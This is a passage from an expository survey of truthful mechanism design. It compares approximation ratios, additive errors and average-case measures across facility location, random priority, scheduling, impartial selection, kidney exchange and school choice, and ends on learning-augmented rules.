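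Aziz calls this approximate Pareto optimality. It gives the guarantee a meaning, but it does not justify using ratios to rank mechanisms. On a street with one resident at 0 and ninety-nine at 1, the leftmost rule and the median both choose Pareto efficient sites, so anyone who prefers the median for its shorter total walk is still weighing one resident's walk against another's. The guarantee also depends on where each agent's utility scale has its zero. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles an agent's utility, but subtracting 0.4 from both numbers turns it into a fivefold rise, from 0.1 to 0.5.

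A designer can also replace the sum of utilities with Nash welfare, which is their geometric mean. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant multiplies the Nash welfare of every outcome by the same factor, which cancels in a ratio. For example, suppose a mechanism elects A with probability p and B otherwise, for the three voters who like only A and the four who like B, C and D. The product of the expected utilities is p³(1 − p)⁴ under unit-range and the same expression divided by 81 under unit-sum, so p = 3/7 maximizes Nash welfare on both scales.

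Ebadian and colleagues proved that the best lottery based on rankings has a ratio of order log m for Nash welfare, with any normalisation or none. That lottery is not truthful. For a related fairness measure that is also independent of scale, they proved that the ratio of every truthful rule grows at least as fast as √m. One agent's very low utility lowers Nash welfare far more than it lowers the sum of utilities, so Nash welfare suits a designer who wants that sensitivity but not one who wants the largest total.

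### Walks or utilities

On a street the town can add distances, but it still has to choose whether to measure outcomes by walks or by utilities. Suppose the street runs from 0 to 1 and a resident's utility is 1 minus her walk, as in Walsh's *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020). For any given town, minimizing the longest walk and maximizing the lowest utility then rank all sites in the same order.

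Which rule is better depends on which ratio is used. One example compares the leftmost rule with a rule that ignores the reports and always builds at 1/2, in two towns with two residents each.

| Residents | Rule | Longest walk (optimum) | Cost ratio | Lowest utility (optimum) | Utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Leftmost | 1 (0.5) | 2 | 0 (0.5) | unbounded |
| 0 and 1 | Always 1/2 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 |
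| 0 and 0.02 | Leftmost | 0.02 (0.01) | 2 | 0.98 (0.99) | 1.01 |
| 0 and 0.02 | Always 1/2 | 0.5 (0.01) | 50 | 0.5 (0.99) | 1.98 |

The leftmost rule makes the longest walk at most twice as long as it needs to be, so its cost ratio is 2. Its utility ratio is unbounded, as the first town shows. If the town always builds at 1/2, the worst-off resident has a utility of at least 1/2. The maximum is 1, so the utility ratio is at most 2, and it equals 2 when everybody lives at 0. In that town, building at 0 would reduce every walk to 0, so the cost ratio of always building at 1/2 is unbounded. A designer should therefore prefer the leftmost rule when measuring cost and the fixed site when measuring utility.

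The comparison reverses because a ratio is most sensitive near zero, and cost and utility approach zero in opposite situations. The cost is near zero when everyone lives close together, so a few extra steps can multiply it by 50, while the utility is near zero when someone has to walk the whole length of the street.

Walks have a natural zero, but the zero for utilities is a convention, and changing it changes the ratios even though the walks stay the same. If a library is worth 2 to a resident at its door instead of 1, so that her utility is 2 minus her walk, the leftmost rule's utility ratio falls from unbounded to 1.5 and the fixed site's falls from 2 to 1.33. If the library is worth 10, the ratios are 1.056 and 1.053.

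Walsh reports that the median, too, has an unbounded utility ratio for the worst-off resident, and that 3/2 is the best possible ratio for a deterministic truthful rule. The town hall rule achieves this ratio when the town hall is in the middle of the street. The scales diverge further if the town may build only at certain sites. Deterministic truthful rules can then achieve a ratio of 3 at best for the longest walk, but no finite ratio for the lowest utility.

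When the objective is a sum, a rule's cost ratio and utility ratio can differ widely. Suppose two libraries serve one resident at 0, ninety-eight at 1/2 and one at 1. Two-Extremes puts the libraries at 0 and 1, so ninety-eight people walk half the street, for a total of 49. Libraries at 1/2 and 1 would reduce the total to 0.5, so the cost ratio is 98. The total utility is 51 against an optimum of 99.5, so the utility ratio is about 1.95. Walsh notes that this rule's utility ratio never exceeds 2.

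Walks on the street can also be normalised. Walsh defines a resident's happiness as 1 minus her walk divided by the longest walk she could have. Someone at an end of the street could have to walk its full length, and someone in the middle at most half of it, so a given walk reduces the happiness of the resident in the middle twice as much. Suppose fifty-one people live at 0 and fifty at 1/2. The median location is 0, which minimises the total walk but leaves the people at 1/2 with no happiness, for a total of 51. Putting the library at 1/2 would give a total of 50 + 51/2 = 75.5. For larger towns of this kind the ratio approaches 3/2, which is the worst case for the median. No deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below about 1.07 for total happiness, although the median is optimal for the total walk.

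### Ratio or difference

The difference between a rule's result and the optimum is the same size whether the town counts walks or utilities, because utility is 1 minus the walk and the 1 cancels. *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors* (Golomb and Tzamos, 2017) proposes judging rules by the largest such difference over all inputs.

They argue that a guarantee of at most a certain number of extra metres is tangible and easy to understand. The ratio is 2 both in a town where the longest walk rises from 1 metre to 2 and in one where it rises from 1 kilometre to 2. They would rather lose a little in the first town to gain a lot in the second. They make the same point about scheduling a meeting. If everyone waits at most five minutes longer than under the best schedule, the result is good even if the best schedule involves no waiting. A factor of 2 can be very bad if the best schedule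 already involves a three-hour wait.

For the maximum cost on a street from 0 to 1, Golomb and Tzamos found the best possible additive error for both deterministic rules and lotteries. For deterministic rules it is 1/4, and the rule that achieves it is the one Walsh uses for utilities. They call this rule phantom-half and define it as the median of the leftmost report, the rightmost report and 1/2.

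Its error is at most 1/4. Suppose first that all residents live in the left half of the street, with a distance D between the outermost two. The three points are then, in order, the leftmost report, the rightmost report and 1/2, so the library goes to the rightmost resident. The longest walk is D and the optimum is D/2, so the error is D/2, which is at most 1/4 because D is at most 1/2. The right half works the same way. If residents live on both sides of the middle, let the leftmost be at distance a from 1/2 and the rightmost at distance b. The library goes to 1/2, the longest walk is the larger of a and b, and the optimum is (a + b)/2. The error is half the difference between a and b, which is again at most 1/4 because neither distance exceeds 1/2. The error is exactly 1/4 when the residents are at 0 and 1/2.

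No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee an error below 1/4. As in the proof that the ratio is at least 2, a rule that builds at y for residents at 0 and 1 must also build at y for residents at 0 and y. Suppose y is at least 1/2, since the other case is its mirror image. With residents at 0 and y, the error is then y/2, which is at least 1/4. The same example gives Walsh's bound for utilities, because the worst-off resident has utility 1 − y instead of the optimal 1 − y/2, and the optimal utility divided by the utility under the rule is at least 3/2.

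A dictatorship has an additive error of 1/2. If the dictator lives at 0 and someone else lives at 1, the longest walk is 1, while the optimum is 1/2. The leftmost rule and the median have the same error, and so does always building at 1/2, which the town could do without asking anyone where they live. Phantom-half, dictatorships and the median all have a ratio of 2 for the maximum cost, so the ratio gives a designer no reason to choose between them. Phantom-half has a smaller additive error, which is a reason to choose it.

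Additive error reverses the ranking of two lotteries, Left-Right-Middle and a balanced version of it. Left-Right-Middle has the best possible ratio, but its additive error is D/4 when the outermost residents are a distance D apart. This reaches 1/4 when people live at both ends, so its worst case is no better than that of phantom-half. Golomb and Tzamos reduce the worst-case error with balanced LRM (balanced left-right-center in their paper), which builds at 1/2 with probability 1/3 and runs Left-Right-Middle with probability 2/3. It is truthful in expectation because nobody can influence the choice between the two parts or the location of the fixed site.

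The weights balance the errors on two inputs. If everyone lives at 0, Left-Right-Middle has no error and the fixed site has an error of 1/2. If residents live at 0 and 1, the fixed site has no error and Left-Right-Middle has an error of 1/4. If the mechanism uses the fixed site with probability w, its errors on these inputs are w/2 and (1 − w)/4, which both equal 1/6 when w = 1/3. With this w, the error on every other input is one third of the distance from 1/2 to the resident furthest from it, so it is never more than 1/6.

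Golomb and Tzamos proved that 1/6 is also a lower bound. A short version of the argument starts with residents at 1/3 and 2/3. Their expected walks add up to at least 1/3, so one of them, say the resident at 1/3, expects to walk at least 1/6. Under a truthful lottery, she cannot shorten her expected walk by reporting 0 instead, so the site drawn for residents at 0 and 2/3 must also be at an expected distance of at least 1/6 from 1/3. But 1/3 is the best site for a town with residents at 0 and 2/3, and moving the site away from it lengthens the longest walk by the distance moved, so the expected error for that town is at least 1/6. If the resident at 2/3 has the longer expected walk, the same argument works with residents at 1/3 and 1.

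The table compares six truthful rules for one library on a street from 0 to 1, with the worst-off resident as the objective.

| Rule | Cost ratio | Utility ratio | Additive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost report | 2 | unbounded | 1/2 |
| Median | 2 | unbounded | 1/2 |
| Always 1/2 | unbounded | 2 | 1/2 |
| Phantom-half | 2 | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| Left-Right-Middle | 3/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Balanced LRM | unbounded | 3/2 | 1/6 |

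Balanced LRM has an unbounded cost ratio because it may build at 1/2 even when everybody lives at 0. Phantom-half has the best possible figure among deterministic truthful rules in all three columns, so a town that wants a deterministic rule can choose it without deciding which measure is right. A town that accepts a lottery has to decide, because Left-Right-Middle is best for the cost ratio and balanced LRM is best for the additive error.

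Adding libraries can make the problem harder as measured by the ratio but easier as measured by the additive error. With three or more libraries, no deterministic truthful rule that treats residents alike has a finite ratio for the social cost. The additive error, however, shrinks as the number of libraries grows. If the town puts three libraries at 1/5, 3/5 and 1 without asking anyone, nobody walks more than 1/5. With k libraries, the same spacing keeps every walk within 1/(2k − 1), and Golomb and Tzamos proved that no deterministic truthful rule has an error below 1/(6k) for the maximum cost.

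For two libraries, Golomb and Tzamos suggest ordering the reports from left to right and building at those one fifth and four fifths of the way along the list. They measure the average walk, since an additive error in the total would grow with the number of residents, and their rule has an error of at most 1/5. In the town where ninety-eight of the hundred residents live at 1/2, one at 0 and one at 1, the rule puts both libraries at 1/2, and the average walk is 0.005 above the optimum. Building at the two extremes gives an average 0.485 above it. If ninety-nine people live at 0 and one at 1, the one-fifth rule puts both libraries at 0, and the average walk is 0.01. The ratio is unbounded because a library at each end would reduce the average walk to zero.

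### What the length of the street does

An approximation ratio does not depend on the unit of length or the length of the street, but an additive error depends on both. The bound of 1/4 for phantom-half means a quarter of the length of the street, or 500 metres on a 2-kilometre street.

On an infinite line, doubling all the distances in the lower-bound proofs doubles the additive error, and this can be repeated without limit. Every truthful rule, including every randomized one, therefore has an unbounded additive error for the maximum cost. Additive error cannot distinguish between these rules, but the approximation ratio still can. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) studies adding a facility to a line that already has one, with agents located anywhere on the line, and proves that the best ratio a deterministic truthful rule can achieve for the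 maximum cost is 2.

Golomb and Tzamos answer that real problems have bounds. Streets end, a ministry cannot spend more than its budget, and nobody wants a room heated to 100 degrees. This is plausible, but the designer has to know the bound in advance, because phantom-half and balanced LRM both use the midpoint. They suggest, for example, using the length of the longest street in the city. Suppose that is 4 kilometres, and the residents of one street all live within its first 400 metres. Balanced LRM then builds at the 2-kilometre mark with probability 1/3. Phantom-half builds at the address of the resident furthest along the street, so nobody walks more than 400 metres. Its additive guarantee of 1 kilometre above the optimum is useless here, and its ratio of 2 gives the tighter bound.

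In other problems, every rule has an unbounded ratio and only the difference is informative. Menon and Larson (2019), in *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information*, consider residents who can name the block where they want a school but not the exact spot. Suppose there is one resident, who knows only that her ideal spot is between 0.4 and 0.5. Wherever the town builds, her ideal spot may turn out to be somewhere else. Her walk is then positive while the best possible walk is 0, so every rule has an unbounded ratio.

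Menon and Larson therefore measure regret, the largest amount by which a site could be worse than the best one. A rule's error is the difference between its regret and the smallest regret that any site allows. They use a street of length B on which each resident knows her ideal spot to within a distance δ. If honest reporting has to be best for her wherever in her interval that spot lies, no deterministic rule has a smaller error than always building in the middle, whose error is B/2. If residents only want to minimise their own largest possible regret, one rule for the maximum cost has an error of at most B/4 + 3δ/8. When everyone knows her exact spot, δ is 0 and the bound is B/4, the same as for phantom-half.

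## Worst-case ratios and typical performance

A ratio, an additive error and a bound on regret all describe a mechanism's worst inputs, which may rarely occur. Gao and Zhang (2022), in *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case*, write that these inputs may be "a drop in the ocean" and still determine the ratio. Random priority is a natural test of this objection because its ratio grows without limit, yet New York City has used an equivalent rule to assign some school places.

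### A bad input for random priority

Suppose 100 people share out 100 items, one each, and each person values her favourite item at 1 and her least favourite at 0. Under random priority, they choose one after another in random order. Nobody can gain by lying, because her report affects only which of the remaining items she gets.

In the bad input, everyone ranks the items in the same order, from item 1 to item 100. Ten keen people value each of the top ten items at almost 1, and the other ninety value only item 1 that highly. All other values are almost 0. Giving the top ten items to the ten keen people yields a total value of about 10. Under random priority, the first person to pick takes item 1, the second takes item 2 and so on, so each person is equally likely to get each item. Each keen person gets one of the top ten items with probability 1/10, so together they add about 1 to the expected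 total. Each of the other ninety gets item 1 with probability 1/100, so together they add about 0.9. The expected total is therefore about 1.9, and the ratio on this input is about 5.3.

If √n of n people strongly value the top √n items, random priority's expected total stays at about 2 while the optimum grows to √n. With 10,000 people, the ratio is about 50. This example depends on people agreeing on the ranking but differing in how much they care. If everyone had the same values, every assignment would have the same total and random priority would be optimal.

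Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that random priority never does much worse than this. They first show that it is enough to consider values close to 0 or 1. Suppose the best assignment gives k people an item worth almost 1 to them. Each turn affects at most two of these people, the one who chooses and the one whose item she takes. After t turns, at least k − 2t of them are still waiting with their item available, so the next person to choose is one of them with probability at least (k − 2t)/n. Summing over the first k/2 turns gives an expected total value of about k²/4n. The total is also at least 1, because the first person gets her favourite. The ratio is therefore at most k and at most about 4n/k, and the smaller of these never exceeds 2√n.

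Rankings alone do not show which people value an item highly. Reported values could show this, but a rule cannot act on them and remain truthful. For example, suppose 10,000 people share 10,000 items. Each of the first 101 people values the item with her own number at 1 and the other items up to number 101 at 0.02. The remaining 9,899 people value item 1 at 1 and items 2 to 101 at 0.02. Everyone values all other items at 0. The maximum total value is 101.

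Now suppose person 7 had the same values as the crowd. Then 9,901 people would have identical values, and all the items together would be worth 3 to each of them. A rule that treats them alike can give her an expected value of at most 3/9,901, or about 0.0003. Under a truthful rule, she cannot gain by claiming to value item 7 at 1. Since item 7 is worth 0.02 to her, her chance of getting it after making that claim is at most 0.0003/0.02, or about 1.5%.

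The same limit holds for everyone from person 2 to person 101 when the claim is true. The expected total is therefore at most about 4.5, and the ratio on this input is above 22. Rules that favour some people cannot achieve a better worst-case ratio, because shuffling the names first makes any rule treat everyone alike without worsening its ratio.

Random priority is thus the best truthful rule up to a constant factor, but it is not optimal. With three people and three items its ratio is 3/2, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found a truthful rule with a ratio of about 1.43. Their rule takes into account how much the first person to choose values her second choice.

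### Adding noise to the values

In *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms*, Deng, Gao and Zhang (2017) describe inputs like the one with ten keen people as very unlikely in practice. They therefore study a smoothed ratio, which adds a small random amount to every value, averages the ratio over this noise and then takes the worst starting input. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, is usually fast despite its slow worst cases.

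Deng and colleagues proved that the smoothed ratio of random priority depends on the size of the noise but not on the number of people. The proof uses the fact that each person has at least a k/n chance of getting one of her k best items, whatever the others want. Her expected value is therefore at least the average of her values for all the items. In the bad input this average is tiny, because almost every value is close to 0.

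If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and cannot make a value negative, a value of 0 becomes 0.08 on average. With n people, the expected total under random priority is then at least about 0.08n. The optimum is at most n, so the ratio stays below about 12.5 for any large n. Without noise, the ratio on the bad input passes 12.5 at about 625 people.

The noise also gives people different rankings. Those who care only about item 1 no longer take items 2, 3 and 4 in turn but spread their choices over all the items, which leaves more of the top items for the people who are keen on them. This depends on the noise being independent for each person and item. If the items are flats and everyone slightly prefers a lower floor, people who care only about one flat still choose the others in the same order, and the ratio can be as bad as before.

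For values that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Deng and colleagues proved that the average ratio is at most 1 + e, or about 3.72. The true figure is much lower. With 100 people, someone who chooses when r items are left gets the largest of r independent values, which is r/(r + 1) on average. Adding this up for r from 1 to 100 gives an expected total of 95.8, and no assignment can total more than 100.

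However, this is an easy test. Deng and colleagues point out that handing out the items without asking anyone's preferences already gives half of the highest conceivable total. When values are independent, people seldom want the same item, so the rule has few conflicts to settle.

### Two kinds of average

Deng and colleagues divide the optimum by the mechanism's result for each input, then average these ratios. In Bayesian mechanism design, where the designer knows the distribution of inputs, researchers usually divide the average optimum by the average result instead.

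The two averages can rank mechanisms differently. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, with optima of 100 and 1.

| | Total when the optimum is 100 | Total when the optimum is 1 | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 50 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| Mechanism B | 100 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.01 |

Mechanism A has the better average ratio, even though it loses 50 on one input and B never loses more than 0.75. In an average of ratios, halving a large total counts no more than halving a small one. The ratio of the averages always ranks mechanisms by their expected total, because the average optimum is the same for all of them.

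Deng and colleagues recommend the average of the ratios for mechanisms that run occasionally, such as school assignment, and the ratio of the averages for those that run every day, such as online auctions. How often a mechanism runs seems a weak reason to choose one measure over the other. A city that assigns school places only once may still want the highest expected total, and mechanism B is better for that purpose.

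### Scheduling one task without payments

Elias Koutsoupias studied Nisan and Ronen's scheduling problem without payments. In the simplest case there is one task and n machines, and machine i needs time tᵢ. Each owner wants her machine to do as little work as possible. The machines are monitored, so one that overstates its time and gets the task must spend the time it reported. The optimal choice is the fastest machine.

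A simple truthful mechanism, called P, gives each machine the task with a probability inversely proportional to its reported time. If a machine reports t and does not understate its time, its expected workload is 1/(S + 1/t), where S is the sum of the reciprocals of the other machines' reported times. Overstating the time raises this workload, and understating it only raises the chance of getting the task.

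When machines report honestly, P gives each of the n machines the same expected workload. The total expected time is n divided by the sum of the 1/tᵢ, which is the harmonic mean of the times. If one machine needs 1 hour and nine need 1,000 hours, the expected time is 9.9 hours, almost ten times the optimum. This is close to P's approximation ratio, which is n, or 10 in this example.

Koutsoupias's other mechanism, K, has a ratio of (n + 1)/2, and he proved that no truthful mechanism has a lower one. If t₁ is the shortest time, machine k gets the task with probability

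pₖ = (1/tₖ) · ∫₀^t₁ ∏_{i≠k} (1 − x/tᵢ) dx

With two machines, this mechanism gives the task to the slower one with probability t₁/(2t₂) and otherwise to the faster one. If the machines take 1 and 2 hours, the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, and the expected time is 1.25 hours, compared with 1.33 hours for P. In the example with ten machines, K takes about 5.5 hours.

Compared with P, K shifts probability from slower machines to faster ones. Gao and Zhang proved that K is at least as good as P on every input, so a designer can choose K over P without deciding how to weigh one input against another.

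Zhang (2017) proved in *Average-case Approximation Ratio of Scheduling without Payments* that if the machines' times are independent draws from the same distribution, the average ratio of K stays below a constant for any number of machines. This holds for every such distribution, whereas most average-case results assume a particular one.

Gao and Zhang then found the exact limit of the average ratio as the number of machines grows. For P, it follows from the law of large numbers. The harmonic mean approaches 1 divided by the average of 1/t, and the fastest machine's time approaches the shortest possible time, t_min, so the average ratio approaches 1 divided by the average of t_min/t. The limit for K is the same. The table compares this limit with the ratio for a machine chosen at random without asking anyone.

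| Distribution of times | K and P | Random machine |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 1 and 2 hours | 1.44 | 1.5 |
| Pareto distribution, with the 80/20 rule | 1.86 | 7.2 |

Both mechanisms do hardly better than a random choice when times are uniformly distributed, but they do far better when times follow the Pareto distribution, under which a few machines are extremely slow.

In the limit, K and P have the same average ratio, although K is better on every input and has the better worst-case ratio. Assuming independent draws also excludes the kind of input that makes the ratio large. If one machine in twenty needs 1 hour and the others need 1,000, a thousand machines include about fifty fast ones, and the average ratio is about 19.6. The worst case has a single fast machine, however many slow ones there are. Zhang considers such inputs very unlikely, but they would arise in a network where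 only one computer stores the data for a task.

### Elections in which the voters are the candidates

When a group chooses one of its members for a prize, a rule is impartial if a member's votes never affect her own chance of winning. The objective is the number of votes the winner receives.

Without randomization, an impartial rule may have to choose someone with one vote although another member has a vote from everybody else. Fischer and Klimm (2013) proved in *Optimal Impartial Selection* that the best possible ratio with lotteries is 2. To see why no lottery can do better, suppose Ann and Bob vote for each other. One of them, say Ann, wins with probability at most 1/2. If Ann withdraws her vote for Bob, her chance of winning cannot change because the rule is impartial. She is now the only candidate with a vote, so the winner has at most half a vote on average, while the optimum is 1.

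Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism achieves the ratio of 2. It goes through the members in random order and keeps a provisional leader. A new member takes over if she has at least as many votes as the leader, counting only votes from members who can no longer win. Suppose the most popular member has Δ supporters, and j of them come before her in the order. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof that the winner then has at least j votes. Since j is equally likely to be any number from 0 to Δ, the winner has at least Δ/2 votes on average.

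The inputs that set these limits are all tiny. When an election has only one vote, the permutation mechanism counts it only if the voter comes before the candidate in the random order, which happens half the time. Bousquet and colleagues call this example "extremely unnatural". Even without abstentions, the most popular candidate gets at most three votes in the known bad inputs.

A simpler rule shows how the guarantee improves with more votes. It tosses a coin for each member to make her a voter or a candidate, then elects the candidate with the most votes from the voters. The ratios below follow from Fischer and Klimm's formula.

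| Votes for the most popular member | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 2.08 |

Under the permutation mechanism, the ratio falls from 2 to nearly 4/3 once the most popular member has enough votes, and Bousquet and colleagues proved that it falls no further. They also designed a mechanism whose ratio comes as close to 1 as desired. It draws a small random sample of members, who can vote but not win, and uses their votes to estimate everyone else's popularity. It then goes through the others from the least to the most popular, so that nearly all the votes count by the time the strongest candidates come up. The number of votes the most popular member needs depends on how close to 1 the ratio should be, but not on the size of the group.

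These guarantees do not assume a distribution. They are still worst-case bounds, but only for elections in which someone receives many votes. The organisers of a prize can often judge in advance whether someone will.

If each member casts exactly one vote, the permutation mechanism has a ratio of 3/2 for groups of any size, according to *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023), and no impartial mechanism can have a ratio below about 1.38. For rules that choose several winners without randomness, *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) gives a guarantee that it describes as potentially hard to advertise to voters. Even if two thirds of the members can win, the winners are guaranteed only a third of the highest possible score. The worst input the paper reports contains 3 of 72 possible votes.

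The worst cases for the ratio are tiny, and with a single vote, a ratio of 2 means a loss of only half a vote. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, therefore measure the additive error instead. They give a lottery for each of the two most studied versions of the problem. The error grows like √n in one and slightly faster than n^(2/3) in the other.

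The ratio of averages can be nearly as bad as the worst-case ratio. *Impartial selection with prior information* (2021) considers two people who each vote for the other with a small probability p, independently. The more popular one receives 2p − p² votes on average. Under any impartial rule, a person's chance of winning does not depend on her own vote. When both vote, their chances add up to at most 1, so the winner has at most p votes on average. The ratio of the averages is therefore at least 2 − p, even if the designer knows p, and this bound approaches the worst-case ratio of 2 as p shrinks.

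### When the assumed distribution is wrong

An average depends on the distribution of inputs, which the designer has to know or guess. On the street, this matters most with several libraries. In *The k-Facility Location Problem Via Optimal Transport*, Auricchio and Zhang (2024) study percentile rules, which sort the reported addresses and build at fixed positions in that order. They assume that residents' addresses are independent draws from one distribution. The ratio of the average costs then stays bounded as the town grows, even for three or more libraries, where these rules have no finite worst-case ratio. The best percentiles depend on the distribution, and they give equations for finding them.

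If residents are spread evenly over a street from 0 to 1, the best two-library rule builds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the reported locations. In a large town, these are close to the optimal sites, 0.25 and 0.75. If instead 80% of residents live in the first tenth of the street and 20% in the last tenth, the same rule puts both libraries in the first tenth, and a fifth of the town has to walk most of the length of the street.

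| Large town | Quarter rule | Two-Extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1 | 2 |
| 80% in the first tenth, 20% in the last | 7.3 | 2 |

The figures are ratios for the total distance people walk. Two-Extremes, which builds at the two outermost reported locations, is the safer choice here if the designer is unsure where people live, even though its worst-case ratio grows with the number of people. Auricchio and Zhang also estimate how much worse a rule performs when the designer uses an approximation of the true distribution.

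Correlation between agents can cause the same problem. The most appealing mechanism in *Impartial selection with prior information* uses the probability that each member receives a vote and assumes that members vote independently. If the members of a large block either all vote for the same person or all abstain, the mechanism's additive error can grow in proportion to the size of the group.

A worst-case guarantee requires no assumption about how agents are distributed, so it remains true when the population changes. It can also help a designer choose a good mechanism, even if the ratio is pessimistic. *Mechanism Design for Locating Facilities with Capacities with Insufficient Resources* (2024) considers facilities that together cannot serve everyone. In simulations with several distributions, the percentile rule with the best worst-case ratio was almost optimal on average, with a ratio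 of at most 1.01. *Designing Optimal Mechanisms to Locate Facilities with Insufficient Capacity for Bayesian Agents* (2024) calculates the best percentiles for a range of distributions, for designers who know which one applies. Other researchers give the mechanism a prediction of the input and keep a separate guarantee in case the prediction is wrong.

### Transplants lost in kidney exchange

Kidney exchange makes it possible to compare the worst case with realistic data. Hospitals may hide some of their patient–donor pairs from the central programme and match them internally.

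Suppose seven patient-donor pairs stand in a row, and each can exchange kidneys only with its neighbours. Hospital 1 has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital 2 has pairs 2, 3 and 7. One patient must go without a kidney. If that patient is at hospital 1, the hospital can hide pairs 5 and 6 and match them with each other. The largest set of exchanges among the other pairs then matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so all four of hospital 1's patients would get kidneys.

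A deterministic truthful mechanism can therefore arrange at most one of those two exchanges when pairs 5 and 6 are not reported, which gives a ratio of 2. If the unmatched pair belongs to hospital 2, the same argument works with pairs 2 and 3 hidden. *Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues, 2010) proves the bound with this example, which comes from Roth and his co-authors. It also gives a lower bound of 4/3 for lotteries, which the journal version (Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) corrects to 8/7.

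Ashlagi and colleagues' lottery for kidney exchange divides the hospitals at random into two groups and rules out exchanges between hospitals in the same group. It then picks the largest set of the remaining exchanges that gives each hospital as many internal exchanges as it could arrange alone. The lottery is truthful and has a ratio of 2. In 2010, they acknowledged that losing half of the transplants might be unacceptable, and guessed that the typical loss would be a few per cent. For the journal version, they ran simulations with realistic blood-type frequencies. The average loss was very small, probably because a pair with many possible partners still finds one in the other group.

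*Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a weaker requirement, that each hospital gets at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. Meeting this requirement can greatly reduce the total number of transplants in the worst case, but only slightly in nearly every large pool with many hospitals of moderate size. Failing to meet it loses many transplants, because hospitals then withhold their easy-to-match pairs, as some were already doing.

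Ashlagi and Roth proposed a mechanism with bonuses for hospitals that enrol all their pairs. It is not truthful in the strict sense, but enrolling every pair is close to a hospital's best choice if the other hospitals do the same and the patients come from the assumed distribution. The result applies only to large pools, and they reported that the two main American programmes were receiving 30 to 40 new incompatible pairs a month. They found that giving hospitals this incentive may substantially reduce the number of transplants in small pools.

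*Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) assumes less about the patients, adding only a small number of random compatibilities to a worst-case pool. The mechanism builds a chain of transplants that begins with a donor who has no paired patient. Hospitals gain almost nothing by hiding pairs, and the chain is nearly as long as the best one that stays within each hospital for long stretches. Truthful mechanisms in this model cannot achieve the longest chain possible when that restriction is dropped.

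### School places

Data on school admissions suggest that requiring truthfulness can lead to worse outcomes on ordinary inputs too. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Students have no reason to misstate their preferences. Top trading cycles, in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools, is also truthful.

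Ortega and Klein (2023), in *The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice*, compared deferred acceptance and top trading cycles with the rank-minimising mechanism, which minimises the sum of the positions of the assigned schools on the students' lists. They called the size of its advantage surprising. It also gave the worst-off student a much better place, although it is not designed to do so. Data from admissions in Budapest supported these findings.

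The rank-minimising mechanism is easy to manipulate. Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Two students rank them A, B, C, and the third ranks C first. The mechanism gives C to the third student and breaks a tie between the other two for A. If one of them claims that B is her last choice, giving her B would result in a higher total rank than giving it to the other student, so she gets A for certain.

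Comparing the mechanisms on honest preferences is fair only if students would report honestly under each of them. Part of the loss under deferred acceptance also comes from ensuring that no student loses a place to someone with a lower priority. In New York City, many schools give large groups of students the same priority, so the designers had to decide how to break ties. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, used the city's data to study how tie-breaking choices affect students' welfare.

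In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) ran the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents as subjects to test whether people report honestly. They compared deferred acceptance with the rank-minimising mechanism and another manipulable rule. Participants often misreported under all three, and the rates of honest reporting did not differ significantly. Parents and students misreported at similar rates, although students made more obvious errors. The guarantees of deferred acceptance assume honest reports, but many parents misreported under it even though honesty was their best choice.

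## Mechanisms that use predictions or are learned from data

A town usually knows something about where its residents live before it asks them, perhaps from a census or earlier building projects. Since 2022, researchers have designed truthful rules that take a prediction based on such information as an extra input and keep a worst-case guarantee even if the prediction is wrong.

### Consistency and robustness

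*Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2022) takes two measures from research on online algorithms, which must act before receiving all their input. An online algorithm can use a prediction of the input still to come, while in mechanism design the prediction concerns facts that only the agents know.

Their prediction is a single point π, an estimate of the best site. Let f(x, π) be the site that the rule chooses when the reports are x, and let o(x) be the true best site. The consistency is the ratio that the rule guarantees when the prediction is right, and the robustness is the ratio that it guarantees whatever the prediction:

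consistency(f) = the maximum over all x of C(f(x, o(x)), x) / OPT(x)

robustness(f) = the maximum over all x and π of C(f(x, π), x) / OPT(x)

If a rule ignores the prediction, its consistency and robustness both equal its ordinary approximation ratio. If the town always builds at the prediction, the consistency is 1 but the robustness is unbounded, since everyone might live at a single other point.

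### One library on a street

For the maximum cost on a street, Agrawal and colleagues propose a rule called MinMaxP. It builds at the prediction if that lies between the leftmost and rightmost reports, and otherwise at whichever of the two is nearer to the prediction. MinMaxP is the town hall rule with the prediction in place of the town hall, and phantom-half is MinMaxP with 1/2 as the prediction.

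MinMaxP is truthful. If the library goes to the right of a resident's home, then the prediction and at least one other resident's report are at that site or further right. Neither depends on what she reports, so she cannot bring the library closer by misreporting. The same argument works if the library is to her left.

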